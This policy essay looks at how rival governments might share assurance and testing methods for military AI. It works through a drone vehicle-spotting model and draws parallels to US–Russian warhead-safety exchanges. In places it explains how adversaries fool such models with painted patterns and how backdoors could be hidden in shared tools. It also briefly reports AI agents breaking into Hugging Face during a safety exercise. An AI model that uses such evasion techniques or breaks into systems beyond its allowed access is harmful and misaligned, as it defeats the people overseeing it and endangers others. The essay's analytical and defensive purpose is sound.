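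Engineers call such grounds assurance. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin et al., 2025), by a team mostly from the Pentagon's AI office, defines it as "grounds for sufficient confidence" that an AI system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks, as long as it operates within its defined scope. The framework calls for developers to write an assurance case, which is an evidence-backed argument that a stated claim is true. For the drone, the claim might be that in daylight, over open country, the model labels fewer than 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles as military.

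### How to test a vehicle-spotting model

The air force might build its case in six steps:

1. *Set the scope.* It decides where, when and from what height operators may use the model. A good result over farmland in summer is little evidence about a city in snow.
2. *Separate the images.* The British Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) requires one set of data for training a model, another for its developers to test it with, and a third for a separate team to verify the result. If the sets overlapped, the model could score well on images it had already seen.
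3. *Measure average performance.* Testers count how often the labels are right.
4. *Look for the worst mistakes.* Testers deliberately try to make the model fail.
5. *Test the operator too.* A tired operator may accept labels without looking at the video.
6. *Accept the remaining risk and keep checking.* A senior official signs off. The air force goes on monitoring the model, because a new camera, a new season or a software update can change how well it works.

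A model's average performance is a poor guide to its worst mistakes. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) contrasts AI with aircraft. Engineers can test an aircraft at two speeds and estimate what happens in between, because its behaviour mostly changes smoothly and they can use physics to predict where it won't, such as near the speed of sound. A model that recognises a truck in one frame may miss it in an almost identical one, and usually no theory predicts where this will happen.

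Suppose a pattern of shadow makes the model miss a tank, and the pattern appears in 1 image in 10,000. A test on 1,000 random images has about a 90 percent chance of never including it. The flaw may not matter much in an exercise, but an enemy who discovers the pattern can paint it on every tank. The guidebook therefore recommends that testers search for such patterns, using the result of each test to choose the next one.

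### The harm tests, adapted

President Clinton's 1996 directive asked whether cooperation would endanger American nuclear systems, improve the military performance of Russian weapons or increase the risk of proliferation. For military AI, a government could ask whether sharing something would:

- help the rival evade or deceive the government's own systems;
- make the rival's military AI more effective;
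- help other countries or armed groups to build military AI that they could not otherwise build.

These versions of the tests and the levels of sharing in the table below are inferences from the warhead case. None of the AI sources cited here proposes them. The last column uses the three classes that Russian specialists used for warheads: public, for the other side's specialists only, and withheld.

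| What to share | Helps the rival deceive the model? | Improves the rival's AI? | Helps others? | Who could have it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The commitment to test | No | No | No | Public |
| The process and who signs off | Hardly | Slightly | Hardly | Public, except for some internal guidance |
| General test methods | Slightly | Indirectly | Slightly | Public, with practical experience for specialists |
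| Software tools | Depends on the tool | Indirectly | Yes, if they can use it | General tools public, military ones withheld |
| Summary results | Yes, if detailed | Hardly | Hardly | Specialists, as pass or fail |
| Failure cases | Yes | Possibly | Possibly | Withheld, except for general lessons |
| Test data and the model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Withheld |

Taken literally, the second test would rule out nearly everything below the first row, because any method that finds errors helps a rival correct them. To share those methods, officials would have to accept some indirect benefit to a rival, as they evidently did under the directive.

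### Promises and procedures

A country can promise to test its models without revealing to a rival how they work. The United States has already made such a promise in public. The Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires "rigorous hardware and software verification and validation" and realistic testing. It applies only to weapons, so a drone that only takes pictures would probably fall outside it.

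It is harder to say how much the promise is worth in 2026. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, President Trump ordered the Pentagon in a 5 June memorandum to rewrite the directive. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the deadline as 90 days, which ran out in early September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has finished.

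The Pentagon's new AI strategy treats some testing requirements as obstacles. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a "wartime approach" to removing "blockers" in areas including test and evaluation. A monthly board can waive requirements that are not in statute. Congress has pushed somewhat in the other direction. LawAI, a legal research group, notes that the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires a standard framework for assessing the AI models that the Pentagon uses. A Chinese or Russian official could learn from these documents that the United States has testing rules, but not whether a particular drone had been tested under them.

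Britain has published more about who makes the decisions. Under Ministry of Defence rules, officials use five grades to rate the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. Cases in the top two grades go to the ministry's second permanent under secretary, or exceptionally to ministers. Defence-wide committees handle the middle grade, and individual defence organisations handle the lowest two. Each organisation has a senior officer responsible for AI, and its board must provide a yearly statement of ethical assurance. The ministry has since published a report on what these officers are doing. The Americans also publish some of their process. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, before formal development of an autonomous weapon begins, a panel must check that the test plans cover realistic conditions, including enemy interference.

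This information could help a rival set up its own reviews. It would do little to help a tank crew hide from a drone, because knowing which committee approved the drone's AI model does not reveal the material the committee reviewed.

The British rules also show how a government can divide a document into public and restricted parts. In the published text, the ministry replaced references to its internal policies with a placeholder. The second part contains a toolkit for assessing ethical risks and is not available to the public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page from a research project that involved the ministry's science laboratory. The page does not give a reason. A list of questions to ask about a new system would probably be safe to show a rival's specialists, but worked examples from real projects might not be.

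### Methods and tools

The Pentagon has published several documents on test methods that anyone may read. Besides the 2025 guidebook, they include *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets procedures for operational and live-fire tests of AI-enabled systems, and the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025). A foreign engineer can learn from the first guidebook, for example, how to write a "model card" that lists a model's intended uses and known weaknesses, and a "data card" that explains where its training data came from.

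So handing over manuals would add little. Specialists could instead discuss what manuals tend to leave out, such as when to stop searching for failures, or how to notice that operators have stopped checking the labels. Jeffrey Ding's work on nuclear safety suggests that this sort of knowledge passes between people who work together. These conversations can easily turn to a particular system, so they belong in the restricted class.

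Specialists could keep the conversation general by using stand-ins, as VNIITF did when it demonstrated its detectors on explosive of a harmless shape. For the drone, they could use public traffic photographs to try out a method of searching for failures. Both sides would learn how the method works without seeing any military video, but each would have to check on its own whether it works equally well on drone images.

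Sharing is also limited because methods for assuring military AI are still being developed. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) says that existing safety certification is designed for deterministic software, which always gives the same output for the same input, and does not fit the ways AI components fail. It adds that use against an adversary can undermine assurance that rests on testing alone. The Ministry of Defence says its own rules are in many ways an "aiming point", because many of the supporting tools are still in development. The Americans were in a similar position in 1993. The Russians would have liked to hear about a process for dissolving explosive, but the Americans' own reviewers would not yet approve the process.

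Whether a software tool can be shared depends partly on what it contains. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) mentions two general-purpose programs for evaluating AI, the British government's Inspect and Singapore's Project Moonshot. Neither program needs to contain anything about drones. A group of national AI safety institutes used both in a joint trial.

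A tool that searches for a military model's failures is more sensitive. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, automated tools of this kind depend on a simulated test environment. For the drone, the simulation would have to reproduce the camera, the flying height and the vehicles the air force expects to meet. A government might be able to share the search program, but the simulation would show a rival what the camera can see. The program could also help someone attack other models, so the government would need to apply the first harm test carefully even if it shared only the program.

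The recipient would have doubts too. It might suspect that the sender had hidden something in the program that made a dangerous model pass. Publishing the code would help, because the recipient could inspect it before using it.

### Results, failures and data

Even a short summary of results can be useful to an enemy. If the air force reports that its model finds 95 percent of tanks in clear weather and 60 percent in fog, enemy tank commanders will move in fog. Reporting only a pass or fail against a limit agreed by both sides would be safer, much as the information barrier at Los Alamos showed Russian visitors coloured lights instead of measurements. The limit could cover mistakes about civilian vehicles, which matter most to the rival's trust and reveal less about how to hide a tank. A pass would still give something away, since a model that is very reluctant to call an ambulance a tank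 may be easy to fool by painting a red cross on a tank.

The rival would also need a reason to believe the result. Bucknall and colleagues describe research on audits whose results others can check, and early trials of secure computing environments that keep test data private. These methods might one day let a rival confirm an AI test result without seeing secret data, as information barriers did for plutonium measurements, but these sources report no demonstration on a military system. A pass would also go out of date. Kapusta and colleagues say assurance depends on continued checks after deployment, and the Pentagon's strategy calls for deploying the latest commercial models within 30 days of public release. A rival could easily receive a result for a model that the air force had already replaced.

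Specific failure cases should stay secret. A photograph of a tank that a model missed practically shows an adversary how to camouflage one, and the camouflage may still work after the model is updated. Specialists could share lessons that apply to many systems, for example that a model trained mostly on summer images may fail in snow.

The test data and the model would fail all three tests. The test images could reveal how good the cameras are and what the air force knows about the rival's vehicles. A rival with the model could search it for weaknesses in private, use it, or pass it on. Britain might not reach the harm tests when deciding whether to share the model, because a model trained on classified data must be classified at least as highly as that data.

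### How AI researchers rank the risks

Bucknall and colleagues consider AI safety research in general rather than military systems. They identify four risks in working on it with a rival. The work might advance the most capable AI everywhere, including harmful capabilities. It might improve the rival's position in particular. It might expose other secrets, such as how a country protects its computer networks. And it might let the rival do harm, for example by putting a hidden weakness, or backdoor, into a tool the two sides build together.

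They then rate four areas of work against these risks:

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival advance | Exposes other secrets | Allows harmful acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
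| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

"In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?" concludes that rivals can cooperate more easily on protocols and verification than on evaluations and infrastructure, though it does not advise governments to avoid the harder two.

Protocols are written procedures and standards, such as a common definition of an AI incident. They mostly record what everyone already knows, so countries reveal little by writing them together. The main danger is that a country will use the process to promote standards that suit its own industry.

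Bucknall and colleagues use "verification" to mean confirming a claim about a system, such as how much computing power its developers used to train it. (Engineers more often use the word for checking that a product meets its requirements.) Rivals can agree in advance which claims to check, so the method need not reveal anything else. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew over one another's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution. Verification becomes riskier if inspectors have to enter a data centre, where they might see how its owners protect it, or if designers have to explain the details of their chips.

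Infrastructure, such as shared computers, has many uses, and a partner could turn it to harmful ones. Evaluations are difficult to share because a good tester tries to find the most that a model can do, and the techniques for this can also improve the model. For example, telling a language model to "think step by step" is useful for testing what it can do, but it also made models perform much better on many tasks.

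The specialists reached these ratings by reasoning through each area, not by measuring, and they did not try to weigh the benefits of cooperation against the risks. The ratings are a reasonable guide to the top of the ladder, where publishing a process looks safe for much the same reason as writing protocols. They are probably too optimistic for military evaluations. The group suggests that rivals avoid sensitive subjects by testing, for example, how often a model produces false or biased content, but that doesn't help much with a drone model whose purpose is to find vehicles that someone might attack.

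The four risks also suggest that a government thinking of sharing AI tools should add a question to the harm tests, which is whether a partner might sabotage a joint product. Clinton's directive did not ask this specifically, perhaps because a hidden fault is easier to find in a Kevlar blanket than in a large computer program.

### When a safety method also improves the weapon

AI safety methods often improve the system itself, whereas a better container did not make a Russian warhead more powerful. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and developers train it to give answers that people prefer. This can make a chatbot both safer and more useful.

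The drone has the same problem. Suppose engineers find that its model mistakes ambulances for tanks, and they retrain it with several thousand more pictures of ambulances. The model now raises fewer false alarms, so operators waste less time and find real tanks sooner.

The best reply is to share ways of finding faults and leave each side to correct its own. After a test reveals the confusion, the rival still has to collect the pictures and retrain the model. This reduces the difficulty but doesn't remove it, because engineers improve a system faster when they can measure what is wrong with it. Bucknall and colleagues make a similar point about tests for dangerous capabilities, which could guide someone trying to build those capabilities.

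The directive allowed research on ageing explosive despite the same problem. A government might likewise accept a rival's drones getting slightly better at finding tanks if they also stop attacking ambulances. That seems a good trade in peacetime, or for a country that fears being drawn into someone else's war, but it is much less attractive to a country whose own tanks are the targets.

Another objection to sharing is that teaching a rival to assure its drones may lead it to field them sooner and in larger numbers. The Ministry of Defence says that processes which build trust in AI help decision-makers to "move faster", and Kapusta and colleagues present their framework as a way to speed up deployment. The objection resembles the worry that locks encourage a country to deploy more nuclear weapons, and the answer again depends on what the rival would do without help. If it would wait until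 it trusted the model, refusing to help delays deployment. If it would field the drones anyway, refusing only means that it has tested them less well. The American plan to waive some requirements suggests that at least one government may not be willing to wait.

### Copies, laws and companies

Russia could copy American testing software far more easily than an American armoured blanket. A government that shared such software could require the recipient to ask before passing it on, as the 1994 agreement did for sensitive information, but it would be unlikely to notice a breach.

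The safest course is to share only software that the government would be willing to publish. This would still allow a good deal of sharing, since the methods in the American guidebooks are already public. The difference from the 1990s is also smaller than it first appears, because the Russians could have repeated Livermore's advice on stuck explosive to anyone.

The lack of a settled legal boundary is harder to deal with. American law has a special category for secrets about nuclear weapon design, so officials reviewing a talk on warheads at least knew what kind of information to look for. No boundary that clear separates military AI from other AI. A program that counts cars at a junction and one that finds tanks may have much the same code and differ mainly in their training images.

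That suggests deciding what to share by whether it depends on military data. A government could withhold any model, result or tool that contains military data or comes from it, and let specialists discuss techniques that they can demonstrate without it. Britain's rule on classifying models already works partly this way. Such a rule would block a harmless statistic about military images, but it would allow a powerful new way of deceiving models if a researcher had developed it on civilian photographs. Officials would still need the harm tests to catch techniques of that kind. They should also expect the rival to set a different rule, as Russia did when it kept the composition of its plutonium secret long after the United States had published its own.

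Governments may not own the assurance methods they want to share. The warhead designers worked for state laboratories, but private companies supply many of the AI systems that armed forces use. The Ministry of Defence tells officials that contracts should make clear who owns the data, algorithms, models and tests. Without such a clause, an air force might need a supplier's permission to tell a rival how it tested a drone.

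### Is there an AI equivalent of a container?

Specialists found containers and railcars easy to discuss because this equipment stays outside the warhead. But the safety of a vehicle-spotting model depends mostly on what it has learned from its training images, and engineers cannot separate that from the model to show it to a rival.

The closest thing to a container is probably runtime assurance. The Department of Defense guidebook describes a monitor that chooses between the AI model and a simpler, more dependable alternative. On the drone, the monitor would compare each image with the kind the model had learned from. If the image differed too much, perhaps because of smoke, the system would remove the labels and leave the operator to identify the vehicles unaided.

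Two rivals could discuss the general design of this arrangement without describing their models, and a rival that adopted it might well make fewer terrible mistakes. But a finished monitor mostly can't be separated from the model, because engineers have to know which images the model handles badly to build a monitor that works. That is the information each side most needs to protect. The arrangement also requires more testing. The guidebook tells testers to check that the monitor recognises trouble in time, that the switch causes no new faults, and that a human who has to take over is not too tired or distracted to do so.

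Simple limits on use are more like a container. The Ministry of Defence says that constraints on a system's behaviour may concern place, time or function. An air force could have the labels turn off after dark or whenever the drone left the region where it had tested the model. It could explain these limits to a rival without revealing how the model recognises a tank, as long as it kept the exact boundaries secret. However, the limits would not stop the model from mislabelling an ambulance in daylight inside the approved region.

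## What channel would an exchange on military AI need?

When American and Russian engineers discussed stuck explosive at Sarov in 2000, a joint government committee had approved the subject, and the engineers on both sides did the same job. An American officer who wanted to explain to a Chinese officer how to stop a drone's AI model from mislabelling ambulances would have no such committee and no obvious counterpart. The United States and China have an official dialogue on AI, but the Treasury leads the American side, and nothing announced in writing appears to cover weapons. It is unclear whether the United States and Russia have any official channel for AI.

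| What the warhead exchange had | US and China, for military AI | US and Russia, for military AI |
|---|---|---|
| Matched government laboratories | No clear match | The weapons laboratories match, but for warheads |
| Experts who had worked together | Some, in civilian research and unofficial talks | Probably few, mostly from old nuclear projects |
| A body that approves topics by consensus | None announced | None known |
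| Rules for marked information | None announced | None known for AI |
| Money | Each could pay its own costs | Each could pay its own costs |
| Leaders' consent | Yes, in general terms | For talks on nuclear risk, but unclear for AI |

The table relies on public statements, and either pair of governments may have a private channel.

Laboratories are probably the hardest part of the channel to replace. According to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), China had no national counterpart to the US AI Safety Institute, a civilian government body, but several Chinese institutions did similar work. RAND therefore saw no great obstacle to talks. That is reasonable for civilian models, but an American who tests drones would want to meet whoever tests them for the People's Liberation Army, and that person is unlikely to work at a civilian institute.

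Unofficial meetings fill a little of the gap. At an expert meeting NTI helped hold near Beijing in July 2026, participants discussed using AI to manage data and detect intruders at nuclear sites. Sandia and VNIIA worked on a similar problem when they tested sensors for stored warheads. Specialists could compare ways of checking how often an AI system misses an intruder in fog, for example, without discussing a weapon.

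### What the United States and China have agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start an official dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted a "protocol", particularly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

On 24 September China's Commerce Ministry announced that the first US–Chinese dialogue on AI had taken place during trade talks in New York. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led it, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. At a summit in Washington a few days later, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold the next exchange in November. The US administration called the November talks "inaugural", according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global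 governance*. The two governments apparently disagree about whether the New York conversation counted as the first dialogue.

It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that both sides had confirmed a meeting on the 27th, evidently of November. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still said on 24 November that the next dialogue was due that month. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but that was a leaders' meeting.

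Both sides had described what they wanted to discuss. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, spoke to people involved in the Chinese negotiations. It expected the two sides to work on a shared definition of "major risk", according to Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. They would also have to settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to include, and what to do when a government fails to report. Another aim was to give China and other countries a fuller voice in AI governance.

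Bessent's plans came closer to assurance. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes him as expecting to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". He was referring to advanced models in general, but some methods for testing civilian models also work on military ones.

The incident channel has a clearer purpose, though its details have not been specified. In July 2026 nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an AI platform, during a safety exercise. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher, wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that if something similar happened between the United States and China, it was unclear how either could assure the other that it was not attacking. A warhead accident raises the same fear, but it would normally happen on the territory of the warhead's owner,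 whereas an AI agent that goes wrong may get into the other country's computers.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks such a break-in would be a likely reason to use the channel. He told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that it would probably need its own technical staff, and that its survival would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information. The 1994 agreement had rules for protecting such information before the specialists began work under it, but the AI channel has no published equivalent.

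### Does the dialogue cover weapons?

After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.) He added in the same sentence that SI should not be autonomous in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). These rules differ, because the first might cover a drone choosing a single truck to attack, whereas the second might apply only to something like a missile barrage.

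No agreed text settles which he meant. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks. In the Chinese account, reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for AI to remain under human control but did not mention weapons in that passage. Trump also announced "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what they would be or when the two countries would negotiate them.

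Even a signed promise would leave most of the assurance problem unsolved. The operator of the vehicle-spotting drone already makes the final decision, but may still believe a wrong label. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could similarly come to rely on a machine's recommendations without clear limits on which decisions humans must make.

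In 2024 Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that humans must control the decision to fire nuclear weapons, but according to TAG24, little further cooperation followed before the new dialogue.

ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the September summit also produced an agreement to speed up work on military crisis communications. If an American drone fired on a Chinese ship by mistake, officers would presumably use a military line to explain what had happened. That could stop the mistake from turning into a war, but it would not let engineers compare methods that might have prevented it.

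### Starting again with Russia

The United States and Russia have less to build on, despite their history. In a declaration issued in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). It is unclear whether this dialogue will cover AI, but it could if the governments wanted to discuss keeping AI out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons.

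The experts from the warhead exchange are also ageing. An engineer who was 35 at the first symposium in 1993 is now 68. Governments could reuse much of the 1994 text, and these experts could explain how to run an exchange, but few of them are likely to have tested modern AI systems. The two countries would have to find new specialists at a time when Russia has suspended even their agreement on civilian nuclear research.

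### Companies, chips and rivalry

In the 1990s, the US and Russian governments employed nearly everyone they needed for the warhead exchanges. The engineer who knows why a military AI model fails may work for a private supplier, which has to protect its secrets from competitors as well as from China.

Triolo said that before sharing information about AI incidents, both governments would need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious ones, and would then have to agree when to tell the other country. China may have a head start. According to RAND, all three of its AI regulations as of January 2025 required some form of incident reporting. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, suggested to Yuyuan Tantian that California could try out cooperation while the federal government moved slowly. That might help with civilian models, but California has no authority over how the Pentagon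 tests its drones.

Export controls cause a different problem. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected. Russian weapon scientists had also resented American limits on computers, but computers were a side issue in an exchange about warhead safety, while chips are central to the competition in AI. American export rules can also apply to know-how, so an engineer might need permission to explain an unpublished test method.

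Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested to AFP (in a report carried by TAG24) that separate meetings on chips might improve the atmosphere. That sounds sensible, but Bessent leads the American side in both the trade talks and the AI dialogue. It will be hard for the Chinese to treat him as a partner on AI while he is their rival in the trade talks.

The larger difference is that Washington worried in the 1990s that Russia was too weak to look after its warheads, and now worries that China is becoming too strong. Bessent wants American companies to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. He said the modest results of the September summit might already be near the limit of what the relationship allows.

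Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, another American think tank, is somewhat more hopeful because he thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes it easier for him to approve talks. Both men may be right, since a government that believes it is ahead can more easily agree to meet its rival, but it could also lose that lead by sharing anything useful.

China does not need American money to pay its scientists. This would make an exchange more equal and remove one reason for suspicion, since nobody could accuse Chinese engineers of coming for the contracts. But the Russian laboratories had a reason to persist while they were short of money, and Chinese engineers would persist only if they found the discussions worthwhile.

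Leaders' consent may not last. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, which one analyst thought made it harder for Trump to deliver what he had promised. Voters may be less of an obstacle. In a YouGov poll that NTI helped to commission, 85 percent of registered American voters supported working with China to reduce AI risks. But it is easy to agree with such a general goal, and fewer might support helping the Chinese military test its drones.

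### Procedures or test methods?

In 2021, before the current dialogue began, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body created by Congress, proposed sharing AI safeguards with rivals. It also wanted Russia and China to promise that only humans would authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Xi's 2024 understanding with Biden partly achieved this. Sharing safeguards is harder, because a government has to decide which ones it can give away.

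RAND proposed avoiding technical matters where possible, because safety methods can also make AI more capable. For example, research into how models work internally has occasionally led to more efficient designs, which would help Chinese developers who are short of advanced chips. Chinese researchers would probably make most of the same discoveries eventually, but RAND thought a lead of even a few months could matter.

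It therefore preferred subjects such as risk-management procedures, agreed "red lines" for dangerous behaviour, how to run a safety institute, and incident reporting. The United States might also learn from China, which has more practical experience of reporting rules. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University similarly thinks it would be easiest to start by discussing how each country sees the risks.

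Incident reporting is a good subject for exchanges on civilian AI, but a riskier one for exchanges on weapons. Two armed forces can discuss who should receive a report, and how soon, without revealing much. But the report itself would describe a failure case, which a government would want to withhold, so a military reporting scheme might have to start by disclosing only that an accident had happened, without explaining why.

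RAND also argued that talking now could build relationships for closer cooperation later, even if the meetings did little more than restate areas of agreement. This advice fits poorly with Jeffrey Ding's view that sharing complex methods depends on established technical contacts. Two officials who have discussed risk procedures for years may trust each other, but neither may know how to find the rare images that make a model fail.

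### Do easy subjects lead to harder ones?

The early US–Russian symposia avoided sensitive subjects but were technical from the start, and the governments eventually followed them with a workshop on taking warheads apart. RAND's distinction between technical and nontechnical topics makes it easy to miss the option of starting with technical subjects that are not sensitive.

The early contacts with China also show how harmless research can create ties that lead to more sensitive contacts. Hecker traces one connection to 1964, when Ray Nix and Yang Fujia were young physicists in the same research group in Copenhagen. The two stayed in touch. Nix later worked at Los Alamos, and when Yang visited the laboratory in 1978, he gave a talk on analysing the surface of a 2,500-year-old sword. Yang also arranged Harold Agnew's visit to the Chinese test site. Nobody could have planned this connection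 from a list of approved topics, and it depended partly on luck.

The official program with China in the 1990s had a clearer plan but was worse at keeping the weapon designers in touch. Discussions of easy subjects partly replaced the contacts they were supposed to build, although the designers might have returned if the program had lasted longer.

The difference seems to lie mostly in who attended. The people who discussed truck fires at the Russian symposia came from the laboratories that built the warheads, so many people at those laboratories already knew one another when the governments approved a harder subject. A dialogue between finance officials, however well it goes, will not introduce the people who test drones to one another.

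A better start would be for a few test engineers from each defence ministry to try their methods together on public traffic photographs and an openly available model. Each government could pay its own team. The governments would still need a small joint committee, including both defence ministries, to approve subjects, and a rule for marking documents before anyone moved on to less public material.

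The United States would have to accept that this might improve Chinese drones, and Congress might well object. If the two governments are not ready for that, Bessent's proposed exchange on testing civilian models would be a reasonable first step, provided people who test models take part. UDN reported that the two sides had been discussing who would participate.
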